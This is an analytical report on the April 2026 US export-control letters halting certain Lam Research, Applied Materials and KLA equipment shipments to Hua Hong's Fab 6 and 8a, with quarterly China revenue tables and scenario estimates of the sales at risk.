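# How the April 2026 halt on shipments to Hua Hong affected Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA

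## What the Commerce Department ordered and where the order stands

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department told several makers of chip-manufacturing equipment to stop certain shipments to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry (a company that makes chips other companies have designed). The recipients reportedly included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, Californian companies that each earn roughly a quarter to a third of their revenue in China. The department sent the order in private letters and has not published them, so outsiders know the terms only in outline, mostly from a Reuters report of 28 April based on unnamed sources.

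### What the three companies sell

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on discs of silicon called wafers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern over it with light, and another machine etches the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this cycle many times, with variations. A flaw in one layer can ruin the whole chip, so the fab also inspects and measures its wafers repeatedly.

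Lam specialises in etching and deposition. Applied Materials sells a wider range of process tools, including etching and deposition machines. KLA sells inspection and measurement tools, a business the industry calls process control. It reported that wafer inspection tools alone brought in 51% of its revenue in the first three months of 2026. The companies also earn money from machines they have already installed. Services made up 23% of KLA's revenue in that quarter, and Applied drew 21% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April from the division that sells maintenance, spare parts and factory software.

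A new fab needs all of this equipment, plus lithography machines, which come mainly from the Dutch company ASML. Etching tools are useless without films to etch, and a fab that cannot measure its wafers is unlikely to find out why its chips fail. This problem is worst when a manufacturing process is new and many chips are faulty.

### What the letters cover

Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters on 28 April that the Commerce Department had written to "at least a handful" of companies the week before. The letters restricted tools and other materials bound for two Hua Hong facilities where US officials believe the company may make China's most sophisticated chips. One is Fab 6 in Shanghai. The other, 8a, does not appear on the company's website, and Freifeld's sources thought it was still under construction. The sources said the department also wanted to prevent shipments to Huali Microelectronics,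 the group's contract chipmaking business, which runs Fab 6.

Freifeld's sources only believed that Lam, Applied and KLA were among the recipients of the letters. The evidence for KLA is now stronger because the company has mentioned reviewing its letter. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

Several details that affect the cost remain unclear. Freifeld wrote of "certain" tool shipments, which suggests that the halt has limits, but she did not say what they are. "Other materials" might include spare parts for machines that Fab 6 already runs, in which case the suppliers would lose service income as well as new orders. Fab 6 also has older production lines in operation, so a halt on everything that enters the building would cost the toolmakers much more than a halt on machines for one new line. One of Freifeld's sources spoke of billions of dollars in lost sales for the industry, especially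 if suppliers were equipping a plant under construction or one that was retooling for more advanced chips.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in its *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) that it was unclear whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban might extend to more Hua Hong facilities.

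### Why Fab 6 and 8a

On 16 March, five weeks before the letters went out, Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its Shanghai plant. The number refers to a generation of chipmaking and no longer measures any part of the chip. This generation is advanced enough for AI chips, and until then the foundry SMIC was the only Chinese company that could produce it. Fab 6 is the most advanced of the group's seven fabs, and according to the company's website it makes chips at 28 and 22 nanometres, which are much older generations.

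Research on the new process began at Fab 6 in 2025. Huali planned for the line to have an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to expand later. A large foundry fab, by comparison, makes tens of thousands a month. Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2023, was already using the line to make prototypes.

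Huawei's involvement was probably the main reason for Washington's attention. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, is also on a US blacklist. Three sources told Reuters that it had worked with Hua Hong on the 7-nanometre technology, and others said that it planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. A second supplier of AI chips would matter to Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to buy domestic processors even where Washington allows Nvidia to sell to them. Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of tools to China’s number two chip maker* describes the Shanghai line as part of a Chinese push to increase leading-edge chip output fivefold in the next couple of years.

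American officials also had a precedent to draw on. SMIC used machines from Applied and Lam to make a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei in 2023, according to *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024).

It is unclear how much Huali's line depends on American machines. Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers had helped develop it, but learned that Chinese toolmakers had. One was the Huawei-backed firm SiCarrier, which tested its equipment at a site in Shenzhen in 2025. If Chinese machines already do much of the work on the 7-nanometre line, the American companies had less to lose there than the order's target suggests.

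### Huali and the listed company

The name Hua Hong covers several companies, and press reports do not always distinguish between them. Hua Hong Group is the parent. Huali Microelectronics is its contract chipmaking unit and the company behind the 7-nanometre plan. Hua Hong Semiconductor is a separate, publicly traded company in the group, which Reuters in March called Huali's sister company.

In December 2025 Hua Hong Semiconductor announced that it would acquire a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for technology upgrades and research. According to All About Industries' *USA Stops Delivery of Chip Manufacturing Equipment to Hua Hong*, the company bought 97.5% of Huali in February 2026. It is unclear whether the purchase included Fab 6. The article lists 40 and 55/65 nanometre processes among the services Huali offered at the time, and those belong to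 Fab 5, an older plant.

The order's scale may be hard to estimate from public accounts, because Hua Hong Semiconductor's published equipment spending may leave out Fab 6 and 8a entirely or combine them with older fabs that the letters do not cover.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, usually restricts a kind of shipment by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. Drafting a rule takes a long time. BIS can act faster by instead sending an is-informed letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence to ship particular goods to a particular customer or site. The requirement starts with the letter.

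A company that receives such a letter must hold the shipments it covers, then either apply for a licence or give up the sale. BIS may refuse an application or approve it, with or without conditions. The letters to the toolmakers therefore formally impose a licence requirement, although most reports described a halt or a ban.

In practice the difference can be slight. Applied tells investors that licences may be difficult and slow to obtain, and that it may not get them on time or at all. KLA warns that a licence may last only a short time or carry conditions. It adds that failures to obtain licences have already harmed its backlog of booked but undelivered orders, and that it may have to return substantial deposits to Chinese customers. BIS has not made public how it intends to treat applications for the two Hua Hong sites. If it routinely refuses them, the companies will lose the sales,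 but if it approves some, part of those sales will only be delayed.

Applied has a particular reason to be careful. In February 2026 it agreed to pay BIS $253 million to settle an inquiry into shipments to Chinese customers and its compliance with export controls. If it breaches the settlement, a suspended order barring it from exporting certain products could take effect. Applied is therefore likely to interpret ambiguous wording in a letter broadly and hold back more than the letter requires.

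BIS's published rules have restricted sales of equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips since October 2022. BIS probably still needed letters naming specific fabs because suppliers cannot always tell which ones make advanced chips. Freifeld noted that these factories can be hard to pinpoint. Huali presents Fab 6 as a 28- and 22-nanometre plant, and its website doesn't mention 8a. Burnham wrote at the end of April that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions. A supplier could therefore have taken Fab 6 for an ordinary customer.

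A letter binds only the company that receives it, which limits the method's effect. An American toolmaker without one may still ship whatever the published rules allow, and so may foreign suppliers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Burnham pointed out that both foreign companies have kept serving Chinese customers by maintaining installed machines or selling key inputs. He suggested that Washington consider the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Freifeld also wrote that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Applied has told investors for years that US export rules have fallen unevenly on companies in different countries and have exposed it to more foreign and Chinese competition. A sale that Lam loses at Fab 6 may go to Tokyo Electron, and Lam might not win the customer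 back if BIS later reversed its decision.

BIS can close part of this gap by turning the letters into a public rule, as it did with letters it sent to the same three companies in 2022. Freifeld wrote that the department has used such letters fairly often under the Trump administration, and that the restrictions have not always become regulations.

### Shipments from overseas subsidiaries

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the order as overdue but told Freifeld that it would have an effect only if it covered all shipments from US toolmakers, "including from their overseas subsidiaries". KLA has factories in China, Germany, Israel and Singapore, and Applied manufactures in Europe, Israel and Asia as well as the United States. If the letters covered only goods shipped from the United States, the companies could try to fill Hua Hong's orders from other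 countries.

Whether the letters close off that route is not publicly known. Freifeld's report leaves the question open, and no recipient has released its letter.

US law allows BIS to control some foreign-made equipment, so a machine from Singapore is not automatically exempt. According to KLA, the published controls already cover certain foreign-made items derived from American technology when they are going to blacklisted companies or to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The 2022 rules also restricted what American citizens and companies may do to support such fabs, even when the goods themselves fall outside US export regulations. These public rules depend on what a given fab makes, however, and the letters may be broader or narrower.

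The answer would also change the cost to the companies. If their overseas plants are still allowed to supply Fab 6 and 8a, they could keep many of the sales with some rearrangement. The order can seriously damage their revenue only if it meets McGuire's condition.

### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the letters, extended them to other factories or turned them into a rule, so they probably still stand as sent. BIS could have licensed some shipments to Hua Hong without the public knowing, because it does not normally announce the licences it grants to individual companies.

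Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Freifeld wrote that the letters could raise tension ahead of the summit. The meeting was a natural occasion to change the order, but no concession on Hua Hong became public. By June the two governments were quarrelling over a different measure, Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said on 25 June that it had responded to new listings by barring exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 10 American entities, and that China was also taking measures against 46 US companies in government procurement.

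Two later American measures also concern chips and China, but neither changed the Hua Hong order. The first was guidance that BIS issued on 31 May to close what many reports called a loophole. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that the guidance confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, regarded it as more a clarification than a new curb. The guidance covers finished chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD. Lam, Applied and KLA sell the machines that make chips, so it did not change their position at Fab 6.

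The second was a rule that BIS released in mid-November. The summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists four changes. The rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It tightens the terms on which foundries and chip packagers may export advanced chips, and it formally cancels a Biden-era rule on AI chips that the government never enforced. None of the four changes deals with chipmaking equipment or Hua Hong.

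The best evidence from the companies that licensing still holds back their sales is in Lam's October quarterly filing. Lam stated that expanded licence requirements had constrained its access to China and reduced its revenue, and that the effect could grow, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). This is consistent with the letters remaining in force but does not establish that they do, because the statement covers all US licence requirements together.

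A bill in Congress could supersede the letters. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it that month. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), the bill would name Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and leading Chinese memory makers as restricted entities and press allies such as the Netherlands to match US controls. If it became law, the restriction on Hua Hong would be public and would apply regardless of who had received a letter. It might also bind some of the foreign competitors that the letters don't cover.

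### China's response

Beijing has responded in general terms. On 25 April, before the letters became public, the commerce ministry warned that the MATCH Act and similar bills would disrupt semiconductor supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). On 29 April, the day after Freifeld's report, the foreign ministry said it had repeatedly set out its position on US chip exports and urged Washington to help keep supply chains stable, according to Newsquawk's *China's Foreign Ministry says it has repeatedly outlined its position* (2026).

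On 4 June, China's commerce ministry responded to the "loophole" guidance on AI chips. In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026), spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls and urged it to end discriminatory measures, but did not mention Hua Hong. China reacted more sharply to the November rule, promising "necessary measures", according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026), but that response was also about AI chips.

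No Chinese countermeasure against Lam, Applied or KLA over the Hua Hong letters has come to light. Any estimate of the cost should still account for the possibility, because the three companies sell to many other Chinese fabs, and KLA warns investors that Beijing may respond to US controls with regulations that hurt its business in China.

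## How much the three companies earn in China

Lam, Applied and KLA together had revenue of $17.2 billion, about $4.9 billion of it from China, in the last quarter each reported before the letters could have had much effect. At that rate China would bring them nearly $20 billion a year. Even a loss of $2 billion, a low reading of the "billions" that Freifeld's source mentioned, would be a tenth of that if the three companies bore all of it within a year, and it ought to be visible in their accounts. A loss of $100 million or $200 million could easily be hidden by ordinary changes from one quarter to the next.

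### China revenue by quarter

The letters went out in the week of 20 April, which fell at a different point in each company's fiscal calendar. It was the last week of Applied's April quarter, so Applied's first full quarter under the restriction was the one that ended on 26 July. Lam was already three weeks into its June quarter, so its first full quarter after the letters was the one that ended on 27 September. KLA's March quarter had ended before the letters went out.

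| Company | Quarter ended | Total revenue | China revenue | China share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lam | 28 September 2025 | $5.32 billion | $2.29 billion | 43% |
| Lam | 29 March 2026 | $5.84 billion | $1.99 billion | 34% |
| Lam | 28 June 2026 | $6.72 billion | $1.75 billion | 26% |
| Lam | 27 September 2026 | $8.22 billion | $2.89 billion | 35% |
| Applied | 26 October 2025 | $6.80 billion | $1.97 billion | 29% |
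| Applied | 25 January 2026 | $7.01 billion | $2.10 billion | 30% |
| Applied | 26 April 2026 | $7.91 billion | $2.09 billion | 27% |
| Applied | 26 July 2026 | $9.12 billion | $2.51 billion | 28% |
| KLA | 31 March 2026 | $3.42 billion | about $0.82 billion | about 24% |

The table leaves out Lam's December 2025 quarter, Applied's October 2026 quarter and all of KLA's quarters except March.

Lam's results releases give each region's share of revenue as a whole percentage, without a dollar amount. Lam Research (2026) put China's share at 34% for the March quarter, and its July release (Lam Research, 2026) put it at 26% for the June quarter. Multiplying these shares by total revenue gives the dollar figures in the table, and rounding could put each one off by about $30 million. The September 2025 figure uses total revenue from Lam Research (2025) and the 43% share from EconoTimes, which also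 reported the $2.89 billion for September 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) gives $2.88 billion for the same quarter.

Applied Materials earned $2,506 million in China in the July quarter and $6,688 million over the nine months to July, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). It earned $2,087 million in the quarter to 26 April, which leaves $2,095 million for the January quarter.

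The October 2025 row is less exact. Asianet Newsable reported that China supplied 29% of Applied's revenue that quarter. The total revenue for the quarter is calculated from Dow Jones' *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026), which reported that revenue a year later rose 53% to $10.41 billion.

### Two percentages for the same quarter

Applied Materials reported in its quarterly filing that China accounted for 27% of all revenue in its April quarter. In the company's *Q2 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 14 May, chief financial officer Brice Hill said that China represented 24% of revenue from chipmaking systems and services.

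The two numbers are compatible. Applied earned $5.97 billion from systems and $1.67 billion from services that quarter, and 24% of the sum is about $1.83 billion, roughly $250 million less than the filing's figure. Hill's percentage excludes another $280 million of revenue, which Applied puts in a category called Other. If most of that came from China, it would explain the difference. This is plausible because the category probably consists mainly of equipment for making display panels, an industry concentrated in China.

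The $1.83 billion figure is the better baseline for judging the Hua Hong order, since a chip fab doesn't buy display equipment. But Applied's filings use a consistent definition from one quarter to the next. Measured the same way in both quarters, China's share rose by about one percentage point after the letters. Comparing the 24% from the May call with the 28% in the July filing would wrongly suggest a four-point rise.

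The percentages in Applied's filing slightly overstate China's share of revenue. In the July quarter, China accounted for 27.49% of the total, which would normally round to 27%, but Applied reported 28%. With ordinary rounding, the regional shares would have added up to 99%, so Applied probably raised the largest one to reach 100%. In the April quarter, China's share was 26.4%, but Applied reported 27%. One percentage point of Applied's quarterly revenue is $80 million to $90 million, so a search for a modest loss should start from the dollar amounts.

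### Falling shares and steady sales

China's share of Applied's revenue fell from 35% in the July quarter of 2025 to 28% a year later, mainly because revenue from the rest of the world grew by 39%. Sales in China fell only slightly, from $2,548 million to $2,506 million. Sales in the United States doubled, and sales in Europe tripled from a small base.

The same effect will probably be stronger in Applied's October quarter. If it again sold $2.5 billion in China, that would be only 24% of its $10.41 billion in revenue.

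EconoTimes noted that China accounted for 35% of Lam's revenue in its latest results, up from June but below the 43% of a year earlier. Lam's China sales in dollars were still about 26% higher than a year earlier, because its total revenue had grown by more than half.

### Whose fabs count as Chinese

Applied assigns revenue to the region where the customer's facility is, regardless of who owns it. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, make memory chips in China, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. Tools for those plants count as China revenue, so Lam, Applied and KLA earn less from Chinese-owned chipmakers than the table suggests. The letters do not restrict tools for the foreign-owned plants.

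Foreign-owned fabs also make changes in the total harder to interpret. If a Korean company expanded a memory plant in China in the same quarter that Hua Hong stopped receiving machines, the three companies' China revenue could stay level or rise even if they lost sales to Hua Hong. A pause in buying by one large foreign fab might also look like an effect of export controls.

The regional totals also combine sales of new machines with services revenue. Lam's release separates systems from what it calls customer support, which brought in $2.47 billion in the June quarter and includes spare parts, upgrades and some new equipment for older types of chip. But the release doesn't divide either category by region, so it doesn't show whether Lam sold fewer machines in China that quarter or did less work on those already there.

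### Lam's fall in June

Lam's China revenue fell by about $240 million, or 12%, between the March and June quarters. Because the figures are rounded, the fall could have been between about $180 million and $300 million. It is the only clear drop after April in the three companies' figures. The letters are an obvious possible cause because they were in force for nine or ten of the June quarter's thirteen weeks.

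The drop in China's share of Lam's revenue, from 34% to 26%, overstates the fall in Lam's sales there. If those sales had stayed at their level in the March quarter, growth elsewhere would still have reduced the share to 29.5%, which is more than half of the decline. Sales in Taiwan alone grew by about $470 million. Korea's share also fell, by three points, even though Lam's revenue there was about $1.34 billion in both quarters.

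The $240 million still needs an explanation. Lam's China revenue had already fallen by about $300 million between the September 2025 and March 2026 quarters, before Washington sent any letters, so a further decline in the June quarter would not have been surprising without them. The letters may still have had an effect, but the March quarter is a poor guide to what Lam would have sold if they had not been sent.

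Customers' timing is another possible explanation. Chipmakers buy expensive machines in batches as they fill new fabs, and shifting a delivery by a few weeks can move the revenue into a different quarter. Lam's results for the September quarter fit this explanation. Its China revenue rose by $1.14 billion from the June quarter to $2.89 billion, and that increase made up about three-quarters of the company's revenue growth. Over the June and September quarters, its China revenue averaged $2.32 billion a quarter, more than in March and about the same as in September 2025.

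The letters were probably still in force throughout that rebound. If they caused most of the June fall, sales to other Chinese customers must have risen enough to make up for the continuing loss and add more than $1 billion. That is possible in a strong market, but ordinary timing is a simpler explanation.

The letters themselves might also have delayed some of Lam's revenue. A company that receives one has to work out which orders it covers, and Lam may have held back some shipments in late April and May that it later found it could make. Chinese customers also had a reason to buy early in the summer, because Congress was considering the much broader restrictions in the MATCH Act. It is hard to say how much either factor contributed.

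Lam's management has said little that would settle the matter. In the July release, chief executive Tim Archer attributed the quarter's record revenue to demand from AI and did not comment on China. Lam's October statement about licence requirements is more direct, but it doesn't single out the Hua Hong letters. The statement is also compatible with that quarter's $2.89 billion, since Lam could have sold more without the controls.

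My best reading of these figures would put the letters' share of the June fall well below $240 million.

### Applied's rise in July

Revenue before and after the letters is easier to compare for Applied than for Lam, because one of Applied's quarters ended almost exactly when the letters were sent. Applied's China revenue rose 20%, from $2,087 million in the April quarter to $2,506 million in the July quarter.

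If the letters had cost Lam a lot of business in May and June, Applied would probably have lost some too, because the two companies' products overlap. Lam may have had more orders from the two restricted sites, or machines due for delivery sooner, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, the two companies' combined China revenue rose about 4% from the quarters before the letters to the quarters after, although Lam's fell.

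A comparison with the previous year is a little less favourable. Applied's China revenue was 4% higher than a year earlier in the two quarters before the letters, but 2% lower in the July quarter. If it had grown by 4% again, July-quarter revenue from China would have been about $150 million higher. This estimate is crude, because a strong July quarter in 2025 made growth harder to achieve and the letters are only one of several possible causes of the difference.

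Weak demand for older types of chip is another. Applied reported that customers spent less on equipment for older logic chips over the nine months to July, a period that began well before the letters. It didn't say where those customers were, but much of the capacity Chinese chipmakers have been adding is for such chips.

On 14 May, about three weeks after the letters, Hill told investors that Applied expected its China business to be "flat to slightly higher" in calendar 2026. He presumably knew of the order by then, so the forecast suggests that any loss was small enough for other Chinese sales to offset. The forecast is slightly weaker than it sounds because Applied's calendar 2026, which runs from late January 2026 to the end of January 2027, includes one quarter of 14 weeks instead of 13. The extra week alone could add about 2% to the year's sales.

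### KLA's smaller base

KLA earned about 24% of its $3.415 billion in March-quarter revenue from China, or roughly $820 million. That is less than half of what either Lam or Applied earned there in the quarters before the letters. KLA's quarter ended before the April halt, so its figure is only a baseline.

The same dollar loss would be easier to see at KLA. If each company lost $100 million of Chinese sales in a quarter, China revenue would fall by 12% at KLA and by about 5% at the other two companies. Total revenue would fall by 2.9% at KLA, 1.7% at Lam and 1.3% at Applied.

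KLA's management called the effect on its guidance "fairly immaterial", so a quarterly loss of that size is unlikely, at least in the period the guidance covered. A smaller loss would be hard to detect from outside. A $20 million change would be only 2.4% of KLA's quarterly China revenue, and rounding China's 24% share of total revenue to the nearest whole percent can hide almost that much.

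## How much of that revenue the two Hua Hong factories could represent

None of the three toolmakers publishes its sales to Fab 6 or 8a, so the figures here are estimates based on round-number assumptions. Losing the orders for a small 7-nanometre line at Fab 6 would cost the three companies a combined $130 million or so in machine sales. Losing the orders for a complete new fab at 8a would cost them about $3.7 billion over roughly four years. Most of the uncertainty is about 8a, because Hua Hong has not publicly acknowledged the site, let alone its size.

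The source who told Freifeld of billions of dollars in lost sales included "other suppliers" as well as the American equipment companies, and didn't say over what period the sales would be lost or how much each company would lose. The source expected the greatest loss at a plant that was being built or retooled. A new fab buys a full set of equipment within a few years, and after that it mostly needs spare parts and an occasional extra machine.

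### The formula

For one company and one site, the estimate is:

*Revenue at risk = new capacity × equipment cost per unit of capacity × the company's share of that spending × the portion restricted and not yet delivered + lost services revenue*

Chipmakers measure a fab's capacity by how many wafers it can process in a month, so equipment cost is given in dollars per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. Suppose a fab adds capacity for 10,000 wafers a month at $100 million per thousand. It would spend $1 billion on tools, and a supplier with 15% of that spending would sell it $150 million of equipment. If the supplier had delivered a third of that equipment before the letter arrived, $100 million would be at risk.

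### Capacity at Fab 6 and 8a

For Fab 6, the estimate below takes Huali's initial target of "a few thousand" 7-nanometre wafers a month as 5,000. The plant's size suggests how far the line could grow. When construction began, the company expected to start with 10,000 wafers a month in 2018 and reach about 40,000 by 2022, using 28- to 14-nanometre processes, according to Shine's *New wafer plant to tap demand*.

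There is no public figure for 8a's capacity, so it has to be estimated from similar plants, such as Fab 6 and the line that SMIC built for 14-nanometre and more advanced chips. Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Shanghai Listing to Be Chinese Mainland’s Biggest in a Decade* gives the SMIC line's designed capacity as 35,000 wafers a month, and the estimate assumes the same for 8a.

That would be a very large addition for a company that was only making prototypes at 7 nanometres in March. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts China's entire output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives much higher figures for SMIC alone, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Part of the discrepancy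 may come from comparing output with capacity, since SMIC's advanced lines produce many faulty chips and may not be fully used.

Beijing's ambitions still make a big plant at 8a plausible. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites three people who said Hua Hong had joined SMIC's efforts because central and local governments were demanding more domestic production. But a target doesn't guarantee equipment orders, and 8a could turn out much smaller or fill up slowly.

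### Why Hua Hong's announced investments don't give the answer

This section relies on a capacity estimate rather than Hua Hong's own spending plans, because the 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) that Hua Hong Semiconductor planned to raise alongside its purchase of Huali is probably not a budget for the new process.

*华虹半导体有限公司关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (2026), Hua Hong Semiconductor's May reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about the deal, states that the business the company is buying makes chips at 65/55 and 40 nanometres and has a capacity of 38,000 wafers a month. (The exchange was still reviewing the purchase in May, although a trade publication had reported it complete in February.) Everything below 40 nanometres stays outside the listed company, in a part of the group identified only as "Company A". Fab 6, which makes chips at 28 and 22 nanometres, must therefore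 be part of Company A, and 8a probably is too.

The other large sums announced under the Hua Hong name are for Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai. South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab* describes a plant there for 65- to 40-nanometre chips. The letters are not known to cover that plant.

The only published investment figure for either restricted site is therefore the original cost of Fab 6. Shine's *Shanghai's biggest invested chip plant to start trial output* gives it as 38.7 billion yuan, or $6.1 billion at the 2018 exchange rate.

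### What the equipment costs

Published project costs include land, buildings and clean rooms as well as machines. The estimate assumes that machines account for 75% of the total, a common rule of thumb. Applying that share to three Chinese projects gives a range of machine costs for older processes.

| Project | Process | Total cost | Wafers a month | Tools per 1,000 wafers a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
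| Hua Hong Fab 6 | 28 to 14 nm | $6.1 billion | 40,000 | $114 million |
| Nexchip, Hefei | 40 and 28 nm | $5.1 billion | 55,000 | $70 million |
| SMIC, Shanghai Lin-Gang | 28 nm and above | $8.87 billion | 100,000 | $67 million |

The Nexchip figures come from The Next Web (2026) and the SMIC figures from Evertiq's *SMIC adds USD 8.9 billion investment in Shanghai*. Fab 6 is the most expensive per wafer, probably in part because its plan extended to 14 nanometres. A reasonable range at 28 nanometres is therefore $70 million to $115 million of tools per thousand wafers a month.

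A 7-nanometre line costs more. Chinese fabs cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Reuters reported that SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older immersion machines. These can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the fab builds them up by repeating the cycle of printing, depositing and etching. Each repetition takes machine time, so the fab needs more machines to finish the same number of wafers.

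No Chinese chipmaker has published what such a line costs, but an old SMIC order allows a rough check. SemiMedia's *SMIC spends $1.1 billion on semiconductor equipment* (2020) reports that SMIC announced in March 2020 that it had bought $543 million of equipment from Applied and $551 million from Tokyo Electron. SMIC was then planning to raise its 14-nanometre capacity from 4,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. If the whole Applied order was for those 11,000 wafers, Applied's machines cost $49 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. If Applied supplies about a fifth of a fab's tools, the full set would cost about $250 million per thousand.

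This check could easily be wrong by a factor of two. SMIC was also expanding older lines, and some of the machines may have gone there, which would make the true cost lower. But 7 nanometres takes more steps than 14, which would make it higher. The estimate assumes $250 million per thousand for a new 7-nanometre fab.

### Each company's share of the spending

The shares below are assumed round figures meant to resemble those in the world market. They would be too high for a fab that favours Chinese tools.

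| Tool type | Share of fab's tool spending | Applied | Lam | KLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Etching | 22% | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| Deposition | 23% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Inspection and measurement | 12% | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| Everything else | 18% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| **All tools** | **100%** | **20%** | **15%** | **7%** |

Together the three companies would receive about 42% of the money. ASML, Tokyo Electron and many smaller suppliers would receive the rest.

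The split among the three companies is similar to that in an older source. Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) listed their total China revenue at the time as $7.5 billion for Applied, $5.4 billion for Lam and $2.7 billion for KLA, a ratio of 48 to 35 to 17. This is almost the same as 20 to 15 to 7, which supports the relative shares but doesn't confirm the 42% total.

### A small conversion at Fab 6

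In the first scenario, Huali sets up 5,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre capacity inside a working fab. Some of the existing machines can do the new work, but many can't. In its reply to the exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor said that moving below 40 nanometres requires advances in deposition, etching and lithography together. The estimate assumes that Huali must buy half the tools, which brings the cost down to $125 million per thousand wafers a month.

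It also assumes that half of the new machines had arrived before the letters. The true share might be higher, because the line was already making prototypes in March.

### A complete new fab at 8a

In the second scenario, which is deliberately severe, 8a is an empty building in April 2026, all 35,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre capacity still have to be equipped, and every American tool is restricted.

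The period over which purchases are spread matters as much as their total. Construction of Fab 6 began at the end of 2016, the first equipment arrived in 2018, and Huali expected full capacity in 2022. The estimate therefore spreads the purchases evenly over four years. Nexchip's schedule is much faster, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026 and full capacity by the second quarter of 2028.

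| | Fab 6 conversion | New fab at 8a | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New capacity, wafers a month | 5,000 | 35,000 | Assumed, from "a few thousand" and from SMIC's line |
| New tools per 1,000 wafers a month | $125 million | $250 million | Assumed |
| Total tool spending | $625 million | $8.75 billion | Calculated |
| Share of Applied, Lam and KLA | 42% | 42% | Assumed |
| Restricted and not yet delivered | 50% | 100% | Assumed |
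| Lost machine sales | $131 million | $3.68 billion | Calculated |
| Lost services revenue | $7 million | $276 million | Assumed at 5% of the tools' price a year |
| Period | 1 year | 4 years | Assumed |
| **Average loss a year** | **$138 million** | **$988 million** | Calculated |

At Fab 6, the services line is only for the 7-nanometre machines that the companies had already delivered. At 8a, it covers the maintenance they would have sold on machines they now won't install, starting the year after each batch's planned installation.

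Before the letters, the three companies' revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year from China and about $69 billion a year in total. The Fab 6 loss would be 0.7% of China revenue and 0.2% of total revenue. The 8a loss would be about 5% of China revenue and 1.4% of total revenue in each of the four years.

In 2022, Rhodium Group estimated how much that year's controls would cost American toolmakers. It counted Chinese fabs at or below 22 nanometres that might want to upgrade, a description that fits Fab 6. Its estimates of the combined loss for Applied, Lam and KLA ranged from $1.4 billion to $5.0 billion. Each company would lose about 9% of its China revenue in the low estimate and 32% in the high one. A 5% loss from 8a alone would be more than half of Rhodium's low estimate for the whole country, which suggests that the 8a scenario is somewhat high.

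### Which assumption moves the result most

The biggest uncertainty is whether 8a was about to become a large buyer of American tools. If it was, the loss is in the billions. Otherwise, only the Fab 6 conversion remains, which is about one twenty-eighth as large, and no reasonable change to the other inputs makes up the difference. Even if Huali had received none of its new machines before the letters, the lost sales from 5,000 wafers a month would be only $263 million.

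In the 8a scenario, the estimate varies most with the plant's assumed capacity. A first phase of 10,000 wafers a month would put $1.05 billion of machine sales at risk, and a plant the size of Nexchip's would put $5.8 billion at risk. The type of chip matters nearly as much. If 8a were a 28-nanometre fab with tools at $70 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, the loss would fall to about $1 billion. If the three companies' combined share were 25% instead of 42%, because Hua Hong would have bought many Chinese machines anyway, the loss would be $2.2 billion.

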